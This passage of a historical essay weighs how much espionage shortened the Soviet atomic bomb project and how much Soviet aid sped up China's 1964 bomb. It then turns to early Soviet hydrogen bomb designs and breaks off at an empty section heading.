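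The Soviet Union could also have built a gun-type uranium bomb, which needs no implosion. Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that its first bomb would have been of this type if it had obtained highly enriched uranium earlier. He dates the first such uranium to 1951, while Chernyshev says the main enrichment plant had mastered the process by 1950. A project that could not get implosion to work could probably have tested a uranium bomb in about 1951. But this estimate may still include some effect of espionage, because Fuchs had also supplied information about enrichment.

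Espionage may also have helped the Soviet Union get plutonium sooner. Chernyshev writes that Kurchatov decided to concentrate on plutonium in 1943, after hearing that the Americans had a working reactor, and calls the decision extremely risky. Kurchatov chose a reactor design that used graphite over one that used heavy water, a rare form of water that the country had very little of. Kovalchuk and colleagues say that this choice made plutonium available a year earlier. They attribute the choice to Soviet experiments and a study of what industry could produce, though Kurchatov also knew that the American reactor had used graphite. If that intelligence decided the choice, espionage might deserve credit for the year saved.

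The shortage of uranium limited how much espionage could contribute, since Soviet mines produced only seven tons in 1945 and the production reactor needed 150. Chernyshev therefore argues that even a decision to speed up the project before August 1945 would hardly have shortened it. Holloway thinks espionage would have counted for more if Soviet leaders had taken it seriously during the war. Chernyshev is right that the uranium in Germany was out of reach until 1945. But if the leaders had decided earlier, they could have sent geologists and miners to Central Asia sooner, so the delay partly caused the shortage.

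Britain is a useful comparison because it had acquired much the same knowledge legitimately, through scientists, including Fuchs, who had worked at Los Alamos. It still did not test a bomb until October 1952, three years after the Soviet Union. Chernyshev quotes the British scientist Henry Tizard: "We knew everything in 1945, but we completed it in 1952." The British government decided to build a bomb only in January 1947 and did not put its whole economy behind it, and knowing the design did not make up for the late start or limited resources.

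### The Soviet-designed bomb of 1951

The closest thing to direct evidence about the Soviets' own design is the bomb they tested on 24 September 1951, two years and 26 days after their first. It came from work that Khariton and his colleagues had put aside to copy the American bomb. Gordin gives its explosive yield as equivalent to 38,000 tons of TNT, and Chernyshev gives about 22,000 for the 1949 bomb, so Khariton exaggerated slightly when he described the later bomb as twice as powerful. A popular history on the website Weapons and Warfare rounds the yield up to 40,000 tons and says that the bomb contained both uranium-235 and plutonium, but this seems to confuse it with another bomb tested in 1951.

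The Soviet Union had a bomb of its own design by September 1951, two years after its first, but without espionage that bomb might have taken longer. Its designers had already built the first bomb, and they owed their trained staff, suppliers and measurements from a successful test partly to the stolen design. The spies may therefore have saved more than two years.

Other evidence suggests that a bomb of Soviet design could have come sooner. The designers gave priority to copying the American bomb for four years, which they could otherwise have spent on their own design. The bomb they designed was also much smaller and more powerful than a first bomb had to be. After August 1949 the country had a working bomb, so the next one was less urgent. According to Chernyshev, the laboratory was also due to begin work on four further designs by 1948, including a hydrogen bomb, and in March 1949 the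 government ordered it to prepare to make 20 copies of the first bomb a year.

These influences would have shifted the date in opposite directions, and nobody knows which was stronger. September 1951 is a reasonable guess for a Soviet bomb without stolen designs, but it could have come earlier or later. The estimate for the uranium route is about the same year. Espionage therefore most plausibly brought the first test forward by one to two years. It could have saved three years or more only if both routes would have gone badly without it. It would have saved no time only if a small laboratory could have developed implosion about as fast as Los Alamos had.

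### American forecasts of the Soviet bomb

Between 1945 and 1948, Americans made many predictions of when the Soviet Union would get the bomb. Gordin collected these predictions and found that none explicitly allowed for espionage. Even Groves, who knew more about the spying than the other forecasters, seems to have ignored it. In principle, the predictions could therefore serve as estimates of when the Soviet Union would have got the bomb without spies.

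| Forecaster | When | Forecast | Date implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leslie Groves | September 1945 | seven to ten years at a normal peacetime pace | 1952–55 |
| Leslie Groves | October 1945 | five to twenty years for a great power | 1950–65 |
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | perhaps six years | 1951 |
| Leslie Groves | November 1945 | fifteen to twenty years if done in complete secrecy | 1960–65 |
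| Arthur Vandenberg, senator | December 1945 | perhaps two years | 1947 |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | five years | 1951 |
| Arthur Compton, physicist | May 1948 | at least four years, possibly over twenty | 1952 or later |
| CIA | September 1948 | mid-1950 at the earliest, probably mid-1953 | 1950–53 |

If the forecasters were right about everything except the spies, the time saved is the gap between the forecast date and August 1949. The dates given by Szilard, Bethe and Seitz imply a saving of about two years, which agrees well with Holloway's estimate. The CIA's probable date implies nearly four years, and Groves's forecasts imply anything from just over one year to sixteen. Vandenberg's first guess was earlier than August 1949, so by this method it would imply that espionage delayed the project.

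But the forecasters were wrong about much else. The United States had no agents inside the Soviet Union, and most forecasters did not know that Groves had cornered the world's known uranium. Knowing this would have pushed their dates later. They also failed to foresee how much Stalin would demand of an impoverished country, which made their dates too late. Gordin thinks the physicists were not really better forecasters than Groves, because the industrial problems Groves had predicted slowed the Soviet project most. Their forecasts were more accurate because Stalin forced his way through those problems. The physicists may therefore agree with Holloway by coincidence, because several mistakes cancelled out.

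Harold Agnew, a Manhattan Project physicist who later ran Los Alamos, said in an interview held by the National Security Archive that he and his colleagues had thought it inevitable that the Soviet Union would be able to make a bomb. They were surprised that a country so badly damaged by the war could build the infrastructure. This fits the official figures. The Soviet test came almost four years before the CIA's probable date, and Dean attributed only one or two of those years to Fuchs, which leaves roughly half the gap or more to causes other than espionage.

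People with excellent information made large mistakes too. Kurchatov had the stolen papers, knew his own country's laboratories and could ask for whatever he wanted, yet he promised that a bomb would be ready in 1947. He was wrong by about two years, which is as long as most estimates of the time espionage saved. It is hard to believe that anyone could date a hypothetical Soviet programme without espionage more accurately than Kurchatov predicted the real one.

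Most forecasters were also vague about what counted as having a bomb, which Gordin calls the problem of specification. Some may have meant a first test, and others a stockpile or the ability to strike an American city. "Five years" became a popular answer, and people kept giving it as time passed, so a bomb expected in 1950 became one expected in 1953. The CIA at least specified a first explosion, but its two dates were also each about five years out, one counted from the first American explosions and the other from the forecast itself.

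Forecasters who meant a stockpile of bombs, rather than a first bomb, were less mistaken than the 1949 test made them look. According to Chernyshev, the Soviet Union had 19 kilograms of plutonium by the end of that year, and the United States had made about 950. The later estimates of years saved are also unclear about whether they refer to a first bomb or a stockpile. Dean spoke of work on the bomb, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy of the Soviet atomic energy programme, and Holloway of building a bomb. The committee was particularly concerned with the Soviet Union's ability to mount an atomic offensive, which would have required more than one test explosion.

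### Less uncertainty

In *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009), Gordin questions whether espionage saved any time, because Soviet scientists checked the stolen data so laboriously and had to adapt so much of it. Rudolf Peierls, who had brought Fuchs into the British bomb project, raised the same problem in his 1995 review of Holloway's book for The New York Review of Books. But Gordin has no doubt that the stolen material spared the project a great deal of uncertainty.

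Removing uncertainty can itself save time. In a hypothetical case, the plutonium will be ready in mid-1949, and a home-grown design is equally likely to be ready in the middle of 1947, 1948, 1949, 1950 or 1951. A design finished by mid-1949 causes no delay, because the project has to wait for plutonium anyway, but one finished in 1950 or 1951 delays the bomb by one or two years. The average delay across the five cases is 0.6 years, or about seven months. By supplying a reliable design at the start, espionage could have saved those seven months on average, even if it most likely saved nothing, as in three of the five cases.

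Confidence also lets people start one stage before finishing the previous one. Kovalchuk and colleagues say that Kurchatov chose the type of production reactor in the summer of 1945, about a year and a half before his experimental reactor first worked. Chernyshev notes that the Soviet project often began building industrial plants before it had reliable data from experimental ones. Working in this order is expensive if the approach turns out to be wrong. Intelligence lowered that risk, but so did the Smyth Report and the American explosions, and the Americans had taken similar gambles without anyone else's results.

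A copied design also made the first test less likely to fail. By mid-1949 the project had plutonium for only one bomb, so after a failure it would have had to wait for the reactor to produce more, and Beria might have punished the designers. Estimates that compare only the expected dates of success leave out the risk of a failed test.

Even a small saving could matter a good deal. Stalin had earlier refused to back a North Korean invasion of the South for fear that the Americans would intervene. According to Haynes, Klehr and Vassiliev, he agreed in 1950 partly because he expected the Soviet bomb to deter them, though they intervened anyway. The invasion began ten months after the Soviet test, so if the bomb had been delayed by even a year, Stalin would have had to decide without a tested bomb.

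## The Chinese bomb and how independent it was

China's leaders decided to build an atomic bomb on 15 January 1955, at a meeting of the Communist Party's central secretariat. The Soviet project had relied on spies, but Mao Zedong hoped the Soviet Union would tell his scientists what they needed to know. Three months earlier he had asked the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, for help during Khrushchev's visit to Beijing. Shen and Xia write in *Between Aid and Restriction* that the request surprised Khrushchev. He replied that Soviet nuclear weapons already protected China and that the country would do better to spend its money on economic growth. He offered only a small research reactor.

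Mao had dismissed the bomb as a "paper tiger" in 1946, but the United States had since threatened China with nuclear attack over Korea and Taiwan. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History treats the January decision as largely a response to those threats. Geologists had also just found uranium in two Chinese provinces, so China could hope to avoid the shortage that had held back the Soviet project. Mao told the meeting that with Soviet help China had to succeed, and that it could also succeed alone if it had the people and resources.

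Two weeks later the premier, Zhou Enlai, told ministers that the work would need at least 300 to 500 specialists, more than China had. When Zhou asked the minister of higher education whether he understood atomic energy, the minister said no. But a few Chinese physicists had trained in the best laboratories in Europe. Qian Sanqiang, who reported to Mao at the January meeting, had spent more than a decade in Paris with Frédéric and Irène Joliot-Curie, and Peng Huanwu had studied under Max Born, one of the founders of quantum mechanics.

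### Reactors, training and the 1957 agreement

Some senior Soviet figures had wanted to help China before Mao asked. Ichikawa (2019), in *Reconsidering “Eternal Brotherhood”*, draws on two letters to the Soviet leadership from Igor Kurchatov and the officials who ran the nuclear industry. In April 1954 they proposed sending China a research reactor, heavy water and uranium to run it, and two particle accelerators. This would give China better equipment for physics than France had. They wanted to counter American atomic aid to Western Europe, and in the second letter they also mentioned the uranium that China, Poland and Czechoslovakia had. They were not yet offering a bomb, and they estimated that the equipment would produce at most five grams of plutonium a day, or less than two kilograms a year.

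China and the Soviet Union signed six nuclear agreements between 1955 and 1958, a count the Wilson Center also gives. Two dealt with finding and mining uranium, one with nuclear physics research, two with building nuclear plants and one with weapons. China agreed to sell its surplus uranium to the Soviet Union in return for help with prospecting.

Soviet engineers took charge of the initial design of the reactor and a cyclotron at Tuoli, outside Beijing, while Chinese engineers supplied the site data and drew up the construction plans. The reactor first sustained a chain reaction on 13 June 1958. The project was officially for peaceful purposes, but Chinese officials told their Soviet counterparts more than once that they mainly wanted to learn how to extract material for a bomb. The Soviet officials did not answer.

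Training probably mattered as much as the equipment. In 1956 the Soviet Union and its allies founded a joint nuclear research institute at Dubna, near Moscow, and China paid a fifth of the cost. Many leading Chinese physicists worked there, including Wang Ganchang, who became its deputy director. He recalled that Soviet colleagues would tell the Chinese physicists whatever the Chinese did not know. In May 1957 Evgeny Vorobyev, a close aide of Kurchatov, came to Beijing with about a dozen specialists to teach at the Institute of Physics. A former head of that institute told Shen that it had about 60 nuclear physicists when Vorobyev arrived and 6,000 when he left two and a half years later. The second figure probably includes technicians and other staff, but the growth was still very large.

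Soviet specialists could also pass on tacit knowledge, which Fuchs's papers could not convey. A former Chinese vice-minister remembered more than 1,000 of them in China's nuclear ministry alone, while Russian sources give 640 for the whole programme.

The Soviet Union agreed to help with weapons only after Khrushchev ran into trouble at home. In June 1957 several of his colleagues tried to remove him. He defeated them but still wanted the support of foreign communist parties, and Mao quickly gave it. On 15 October 1957 the two countries signed an agreement under which the Soviet Union would provide missiles, industrial equipment for enriching uranium, and a teaching model of an atomic bomb with drawings. It would also supply uranium hexafluoride, the compound the enrichment plant would process, so that the plant could start work. Shen and Xia are convinced that Khrushchev made the decision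 personally, to repay Mao.

China's enrichment plant was at Lanzhou, in the north-west. It used gaseous diffusion, in which uranium gas passes through porous barriers that let the lighter uranium-235 through slightly faster. Each pass separates very little, so a plant has to repeat the process many times. Ichikawa reports that the Soviet Union delivered diffusion machines, and also dismantled an electromagnetic separator at Kurchatov's institute and shipped it to China with its 250 tons of magnets.

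### Lectures on a 1951 bomb

On 18 June 1958 a small group of weapon designers arrived from Arzamas-16, the secret laboratory where Khariton's team had built the first Soviet bombs. They stayed until 2 August. Evgeny Negin explained the design of the explosive charge, Viktor Gavrilov the general physics and Nikolai Maslov the bomb's casing and automatic equipment. An official in Moscow had instructed specialists leaving for China that year to tell the Chinese how to make a bomb.

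The Soviet Union limited its help, however. Each specialist could lecture only on the part of the 1951 Soviet design he had been responsible for, and Soviet leaders rejected a proposal to share a more advanced bomb. Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who managed China's weapons programmes, later complained that the Soviet Union wanted China to copy outdated equipment so that it would stay well behind.

The lectures were limited but still revealed a lot. If they described the bomb that the Soviet Union tested in September 1951, Chinese scientists heard in about six weeks how to build a better bomb than the one Fuchs had described. Soviet physicists, however, had been able to go back to thousands of pages of stolen documents, while the Chinese had only heard the design explained and would have to wait for the promised model and drawings.

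Some advisers who went to China as teachers were less helpful than the weapon designers. They never received clear instructions about what they could disclose. According to a 1957 report to the Soviet leadership, they were so afraid of revealing secrets that they repeated what the Chinese already knew from newspapers.

### The withheld model and the departure of the advisers

Khrushchev began to regret the agreement within a year. In the summer of 1958 China shelled Jinmen, an island held by the rival government on Taiwan, without consulting Moscow. Khrushchev then had to declare publicly that Soviet nuclear weapons protected China, and he feared that Mao would drag him into a war with the United States.

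During the fighting, an American Sidewinder, a new air-to-air missile, landed in China without exploding. Soviet engineers wanted to study it, but the Chinese kept it for months, and its guidance sensor was missing when they handed it over. Shen and Xia think this dispute helped persuade Khrushchev to withhold the model bomb.

Soviet officials stalled before refusing to send the model. They asked China to build a special storeroom for it, then said the finished storeroom was not secure enough. According to a later Russian account, the model and its documents sat under guard in sealed railway wagons for about half a year while nobody gave the order to send them.

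On 20 June 1959 the Soviet party leadership wrote to Beijing that it was suspending delivery. The Soviet Union was negotiating a ban on nuclear tests with the United States and Britain, and Western governments might wreck the talks if they learned that it had given China a bomb. The Soviet leaders proposed reconsidering in two years. They also argued that the delay would do no harm, because China would need at least two years to produce fissile material and would have no use for the bomb's technical data until then.

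This argument about the critical path was partly sound. But learning how to build a bomb takes time, and designers can do much of that learning while they wait for the material. China would now have to learn without the model.

The test-ban talks were a real concern but probably not the only reason. Khrushchev was by then secure in power, so he no longer needed Mao's support, and the two leaders quarrelled openly in October 1959. Soviet ministries answered Chinese requests more slowly, and advisers came under stricter orders about secrets. In June 1960 Moscow recalled all its specialists at the Institute of Atomic Energy. Five engineers who had been installing equipment at Lanzhou left on 8 July, and by 23 August no Soviet specialists remained in the Chinese nuclear industry. The departing specialists took important blueprints with them, although some gave documents to their Chinese colleagues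 before leaving.

Mao told a party meeting that July that if Khrushchev had handed over the technology, it would have been a difficult debt to repay. Other leaders were less inclined to see the withdrawal as a blessing, but they all concluded that China should rely on itself, though without working in isolation. In the same month, Nie proposed collecting scientific intelligence in capitalist countries, and Zhou wrote that China should buy essential technical material from the West and acquire by "other means" whatever it could not buy.

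### Why the first bomb used uranium

The Soviet Union had promised to help with 30 nuclear industrial projects. By September 1960 only nine were complete. Design work was finished or nearly finished for 16 projects, as was the supply of equipment for 13. Nine projects had to shut down completely because they lacked Soviet equipment and materials.

The projects that mattered most for a first bomb were at very different stages. The description of each plant's state comes from the official Chinese history of the nuclear industry (Li Jue and others, 1987), as quoted by Ichikawa. The other dates in the table come from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History.

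| Plant | When Soviet help ended | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium enrichment at Lanzhou | Essentially built, with most equipment in place | First highly enriched uranium in January 1964 |
| Plutonium reactor at Jiuquan | Foundations dug and concrete base just poured | Work stopped, then resumed; first weapons-grade plutonium in September 1968 |
| Plant to separate the plutonium | Awaiting a decision to build | Needed before the reactor could supply a bomb |

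China therefore concentrated on uranium, a choice it seems to have made before the last advisers left. *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?*, an article in a defence journal, dates the choice to April 1960, citing *China Builds the Bomb* (1988) by the historians John Lewis and Xue Litai. The article attributes the choice mainly to slow progress at Jiuquan. By August China had no real alternative. The Soviet Union and China reached their first bombs by opposite routes. Stalin's project had plutonium two years before it had highly enriched uranium, while China had enriched uranium more than four years before it had weapons-grade plutonium.

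China's designers chose to use their uranium in an implosion bomb rather than a gun-type bomb. Implosion works with uranium as well as plutonium, and it needs less uranium than a gun-type bomb does. It was also the method that the Soviet lecturers had explained.

### Four years without Soviet help

The Chinese weapons laboratory, the Ninth Institute, dated from 1958. Its first job was to receive and study the Soviet model and data. When these did not arrive, its scientists had to begin designing a bomb themselves. *The short march to China's hydrogen bomb* (Zhang, 2024) dates the start of this work to early 1960.

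The Chinese scientists used the Soviet lectures but could not rely on them. According to a story often told in China, the institute's theorists got a result that disagreed with a figure from the lectures, and they repeated the calculation nine times. Zhou Guangzhao, a physicist who had returned from several years at the Soviet-led institute in Dubna, then showed that the Soviet figure could not be right. Khariton's group had checked Fuchs's papers in much the same way.

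Lanzhou was a different problem because the plant existed but its builders had left. Shen and Xia quote a finding by Liu Yanqiong and Liu Jifeng, of China's National University of Defense Technology, that China received advanced Soviet technology for the research reactor but not for the gaseous diffusion plant or its barriers. This seems to conflict with evidence that the plant contained Soviet machines, but the Soviet Union most likely supplied the machines without teaching the Chinese how to make the barriers inside them. Chinese engineers then had to finish installing the equipment, learn to run it and work out how to produce the barriers themselves. They also had to build a plant for nuclear fuel elements without help, and they often restarted half-finished projects because they did not understand the technology well enough to continue.

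They did all this during a famine. Mao's Great Leap Forward, a campaign that forced farmers into collectives, began in 1958 and led to the deaths of an estimated 20 to 30 million people. Research at the new weapons base in Qinghai slowed drastically, and many people in the programme went hungry. The programme had already lost some potential recruits to an earlier political campaign, in which the party sent about 30 per cent of Peking University's physics graduates to the countryside as "rightists".

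In 1961 some officials questioned whether a starving country should keep paying for a bomb, but Mao insisted that it should. That July the party leadership ordered other ministries to give the nuclear ministry 86 senior scientists and engineers, 14 factory and mine directors, several equipment factories, a technical school and an experienced team of miners. A hospital in Beijing was to treat the nuclear ministry's patients. In November 1962 Zhou took charge of a special commission of seven vice-premiers and seven ministers to speed up the first test.

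In March 1963 Deng Jiaxian, who led the Ninth Institute's theorists, submitted a preliminary design for the bomb. On 20 November the institute fired an implosion device without its uranium core, to test the rest of the bomb. The Lanzhou plant produced its first highly enriched uranium two months later, and by the summer of 1964 everything had gone to the test site at Lop Nur, in the western desert.

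By September the timing of the test had become a political decision. Zhou wrote to Mao that it could take place between mid-October and early November, in the following spring, or later still if there were strategic reasons to wait. Preparations would take at least 20 days. Zhou later said that the leadership had deliberately waited until after a conference of non-aligned countries. China exploded the bomb on 16 October, on top of a steel tower, with the force of 22,000 tons of TNT.

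China developed a bomb well before its own deadline. In July 1959, soon after the Soviet letter, Zhou had given the programme eight years to do so. The nuclear ministry planned to make a breakthrough within three years, master the technology within five and have bombs in stock within eight, or by 1967. The first test came after a little more than five years. That test did not mean China had a stockpile, but it dropped a bomb from an aircraft in May 1965 and fired one on a missile in October 1966, so it had usable weapons before the deadline.

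China's programme still took nine years and nine months, more than twice as long as the Soviet programme took after Stalin's decree of August 1945. China's much poorer industry, the famine and the loss of Soviet help explain some of the difference. The two starting dates are also not quite equivalent, because Kurchatov had been working on the bomb for nearly three years by 1945, while China barely had a laboratory in January 1955.

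### The claim about Klaus Fuchs

Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman, two American weapons scientists, claimed in *The Nuclear Express* (2009) that Qian Sanqiang travelled to East Germany in July 1959 and spent the summer with Fuchs, going through the design of the plutonium bomb that destroyed Nagasaki. If true, this would give China a direct connection to the American bomb. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History repeats the claim as fact but cites no source for the meeting.

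The dates make such a meeting possible. According to the Nuclear Museum's biography of Fuchs, Britain released him from prison on 23 June 1959 and he left for East Germany. China received the Soviet letter withholding the model bomb three days later, so Qian had a strong reason to seek him out. But East Germany was a Soviet satellite, and it would be strange if Moscow had let its former spy teach Chinese scientists bomb design just after refusing to send them a model. Qian and Fuchs could have met in secret, or Soviet officials might have thought a 1945 design too old to matter, but without a document or a witness these are guesses.

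Other claims in Reed and Stillman's *The Nuclear Express* have also met with scepticism. The book says that Moscow freely shared its stolen atomic secrets with Mao. *Sino-Soviet Nuclear Collaboration Revisionism?* (2008), a post on a blog about Chinese history, points out that this does not fit the well-known Soviet reluctance to help. A reviewer for the American Physical Society even doubted that Soviet officials had passed on the bomb's design in June 1958, partly because the Soviet Union used plutonium and China used uranium. That objection is weak, because an implosion bomb can use either material and Negin himself described the lectures. The reviewer was more convincing in rejecting the idea that nuclear technology is a single secret that can be put into words, since China had to create whole industries whatever Fuchs or Negin told its physicists.

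Even if Fuchs did brief Qian, he is unlikely to have saved China much time. He had left Los Alamos in 1946 and had been in prison for nine years. Chinese scientists had heard about a later Soviet design the summer before, and they still took until March 1963 to produce their own. Fuchs could have helped them check the Soviet lectures, as Hall's papers had helped Moscow check Fuchs's. But the bomb also had to wait for uranium, and Fuchs could do little to get the Lanzhou plant running sooner.

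### The argument over credit

In China the bomb became a symbol of self-reliance. The project was code-named 596, after the year and month of the Soviet letter, and its workers wore badges with the number. The official history of 1987 describes Soviet aid as inadequate and credits the success to Chinese scientists and engineers, a view that some historians in Japan also adopted. But the same book records that the Lanzhou enrichment plant was nearly complete when the Soviet engineers left, which undermines the idea that China did everything alone.

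Khrushchev, by contrast, told a Japanese politician on 3 October 1964, less than two weeks before the test, that the Chinese would be able to explode a bomb because the Soviet Union had given them equipment and taught them how to do it. He also claimed to have kept no secrets from them, which was untrue, since he had personally withheld the model bomb. It suited him to take some credit for a success he could no longer prevent.

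Ichikawa uses Kurchatov's letters to challenge the Chinese account. The letters show that leading figures in the Soviet programme sincerely wanted to transfer nuclear technology on a large scale and had begun planning to do so before China had a programme. They are good evidence of what those figures intended, but they date from before the weapons agreement and deal with research equipment, so they cannot settle how much China received later. The diffusion machines are better evidence of what China received. Ichikawa notes that a photograph of Chinese enrichment equipment in the official history looks much like a known Soviet model.

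*Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* argues that the programme did not depend on Soviet aid. It relies on Liu and Liu, who found that the Soviet Union never supplied the promised initial designs for the research reactor, and that China was still on course to test a bomb in 1964 or 1965 after the Soviet advisers had left. These findings do not establish that the programme was independent, because Soviet specialists had been helping for about five years by the time they left, and China may have needed that early help.

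The article is more persuasive about management. It draws on Lewis and Xue, who credit Nie Rongzhen with an organisation that kept overall control while letting people at each site decide for themselves. Nie also gave scientists unusual freedom in their work and protected them from political campaigns. Good management helps explain why China could finish what the Soviet engineers had started, but it could not have replaced the machines at Lanzhou.

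Shen and Xia give the Soviet Union the most credit. They conclude that China could not have tested a bomb in 1964 without the six agreements, because no other country would have provided that help. China might well have built a bomb without any Soviet help, but it would have done so later. Given the importance of Lanzhou, their conclusion about the 1964 date is difficult to dispute.

Better evidence about the Chinese side is becoming available. *The Untold Story of China's Nuclear Weapon Development and Testing* (Zhang, 2025) draws on memoirs and articles that Chinese weapon scientists have been publishing since the 1990s. The Arms Control Association's *September 2026 Books of Note* (2026) describes the book as revising and expanding the standard accounts. The memoirs and articles can show how the scientists designed the bomb, which Soviet archives reveal little about. They need to be read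 with some care, because scientists who worked through a famine to build the bomb have as much reason to stress their own part as Khariton or the retired KGB officers did.

### How many years Soviet help saved

*Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* reports that Soviet leaders and scientists repeatedly claimed to have saved China at least 15 years. It takes the figure from Liu and Liu but rejects the claim. If the claim were true, China without Soviet help would have tested its first bomb in late 1979 at the earliest, nearly 25 years after deciding to build one.

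The plutonium works at Jiuquan provide a rough check on how much Soviet help sped up the bomb, because Chinese engineers had to build almost all of the works without it. Jiuquan produced weapons-grade plutonium in September 1968, eight years after the last advisers left and more than four and a half years after Lanzhou first enriched uranium. If Lanzhou had also been little more than foundations in 1960 and had taken as long to finish, China would have had its enriched uranium in 1968. Allowing the same interval of about nine months before the test, it would have had a bomb in the middle of 1969.

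This date could be too late, because China stopped work on the reactor to concentrate on uranium and would have built the reactor faster if it had been the only hope. It could also be too early, because Soviet engineers had already helped to plan the reactor and Soviet teachers had trained many of the people who completed it. Without any of the six agreements, China would have lacked that training as well. It therefore seems plausible that Soviet help saved China about five years, and possibly more, but a saving of 15 years would require Chinese engineers to have been far slower than they were at Jiuquan.

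China lost some of that saved time when the Soviet advisers left. In June 1959, Soviet experts thought China needed at least two more years to produce fissile material if they stayed to help. It took four and a half years. The withdrawal may account for much of the difference, but the famine also slowed the work, and the experts' estimate was only a minimum.

Soviet help probably saved China more time than espionage had saved the Soviet Union, because Soviet engineers had built most of the plant that would supply the first Chinese bomb.

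## The hydrogen bomb in the Soviet Union and China

The Soviet Union and China both later built hydrogen bombs, with much less outside help than they had received with their first atomic bombs. A hydrogen bomb uses a fission bomb to make light nuclei fuse, which can release far more energy than fission alone.

The hydrogen bomb is a better test than the atomic bomb of whether a follower needs the leader's secrets, because most of the secrets available to steal were wrong. Klaus Fuchs left Los Alamos in June 1946, when American physicists still favoured an approach that turned out not to work. China never received a hydrogen bomb design. Yet the Soviet Union tested a bomb of the successful type about three years after the United States did, and China went from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb faster than any of the other early nuclear powers.

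### The American mistake

Edward Teller, the physicist who led American research on the hydrogen bomb, had worked since 1942 on a design called the Super. A fission bomb would heat part of a large quantity of hydrogen fuel until it began to fuse, and the reaction would then spread through the rest. Fuchs attended a secret conference on the Super at Los Alamos in April 1946. In January 1950 President Truman ordered the work to continue, but within months new calculations by Stanislaw Ulam, Enrico Fermi and others showed that the fuel would be extremely hard to ignite and that the reaction would probably die out.

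Hans Bethe, who had led the Los Alamos theorists during the war, described this failure in a secret history in May 1952. *The H-Bomb* (Hirsch and Mathews 1990) quotes his conclusion that "every important point" of the 1946 programme had been wrong. Bethe thought that if Soviet physicists had relied on Fuchs's information, they must have failed in the same way.

Early in 1951 Teller and Ulam realised that a fission bomb could compress a separate package of fusion fuel, which would then burn much more efficiently than in earlier designs. The United States first tested this two-stage design on 1 November 1952. The explosion, called Mike, was equal to more than ten million tons of TNT.

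Bethe and Teller disagreed about how hard the idea had been to find. Bethe attributed it to a series of accidents and thought it would be "a most remarkable coincidence" if the Soviet project had taken a similar course. Teller replied that it was a fairly small change to ideas discussed at the 1946 conference, which Fuchs had attended and Bethe had not. They were arguing both about whether a follower could be expected to find a central idea without help and about American politics. Wellerstein and Geist (2017) explain in *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* that Teller's view implied that opponents of his early work, such as Robert Oppenheimer, had squandered an American lead, while Bethe's implied that they had been right to hold back.

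### Two Soviet designs, one of them copied

In September 1945 the physicist Yakov Frenkel wrote to Igor Kurchatov that a fission bomb might be hot enough to fuse light nuclei. Frenkel did not know that Kurchatov was already receiving intelligence about American work on the same idea. The open press was another source. In October 1945 the London Times reported a speech by the physicist Marcus Oliphant, who said that a bomb 100 times more powerful than those dropped on Japan was possible. Goncharov (1996) judges in *Thermonuclear Milestones* that espionage aided the early Soviet theoretical work but that Soviet physicists reached many of the important ideas independently.

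From 1946 a group under Yakov Zeldovich worked on a design it called the Tube. *“Different minds” in the jigsaw puzzle of H-bomb story* (Gorelik, 2020) describes it as the American Super under another name. A detailed report from Fuchs in the spring of 1948 persuaded Stalin to expand the effort, and in June the project brought in academic physicists to help Zeldovich with calculations. One of them was Andrei Sakharov, then in his twenties. Within two months he had come to doubt the Tube and had invented an alternative, a single bomb containing layers of fusion fuel. He named it after a Russian layered pastry, and English-speaking writers call it the layer cake.

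The Soviet Union tested the layer cake on 12 August 1953. It exploded with the force of 400,000 tons of TNT, about 20 times as much as the Nagasaki bomb, though only a fifth of the energy came from fusion. American experts have usually dismissed it as an enhanced fission bomb. Wellerstein and Geist think this is too harsh. An aircraft could carry the layer cake, while the Mike device weighed about 80 tons. Soviet designers also expected to develop a version several times as powerful, but they struggled because a larger one used too much expensive material.

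The first known record of a Soviet two-stage design is a short memo by Zeldovich and Sakharov from January 1954. Its sketch shows a fission bomb at one end of a box and what looks like a layer cake, the design of the 1953 bomb, at the other, so the earlier bomb had apparently become the second stage of the new one. The Soviet Union tested a two-stage bomb on 22 November 1955 at about half its full power, releasing the equivalent of 1.6 million tons of TNT. *Sakharov's H-bomb* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 1990) argues on this basis that the Soviet Union was three years behind the United States. The often-quoted gap of ten months comes from counting the 1953 bomb.

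### The cost of a misleading secret

Gorelik writes that the Americans recognised the Super as a dead end in early 1950, but that the Soviet project kept working on the Tube until the end of 1953. Fuchs had passed on the American mistake, but he was under arrest by February 1950 and could not pass on the correction. After that, news that the Super did not work would have been the most useful intelligence a spy could give Moscow.

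The time lost to the Tube is hard to estimate. Sakharov's group made progress on the layer cake throughout, so the Tube did not stop the whole programme. But Zeldovich helped write the two-stage memo within weeks after the project abandoned the Tube, which suggests that the copied design had kept an excellent physicist from more useful work.

Not all of Fuchs's information was misleading, though. In 1946 he and the mathematician John von Neumann worked out a way for a fission bomb to compress fusion fuel, and a version of it later became part of the American two-stage design. In *Tales of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*, De Geer (2018) recalls that Vladimir Barkovsky, a former Soviet intelligence chief, told a conference he had collected Fuchs's papers on this method in London on 13 March 1948, and showed the audience the sketches.

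Zeldovich saw the idea and ignored it. Sakharov might have made more use of it, since his own design depended on compression and he had already suggested using an extra fission charge to produce it. But in March 1949 Beria refused to let Sakharov's superior, Igor Tamm, see the intelligence, to avoid showing it to "unnecessary persons". Secrecy had protected the spies during the first bomb project, but it now kept a good idea from the people best prepared to use it.

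The Soviet hydrogen bomb is a less clear case of independent discovery than it first appears, because Zeldovich had read Fuchs's idea nearly six years before he signed the memo. Wellerstein and Geist conclude from declassified Soviet documents that stolen information was of limited value and did not produce either Soviet bomb. They are probably right, but nobody can rule out that Zeldovich remembered some of what he had read.

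Information may also have travelled from the Soviet Union to the United States. Arnold Kramish, who worked with the CIA on estimates of Soviet nuclear progress, told De Geer that he had given Ulam intelligence about Soviet experiments in compressing fusion fuel shortly before Ulam's breakthrough. Kramish believed this had inspired Ulam. Hirsch and Mathews trace the idea to Ulam's work on improving fission bombs, and Kramish's recollection is weak evidence against their account.

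### Did the Americans give it away by testing?

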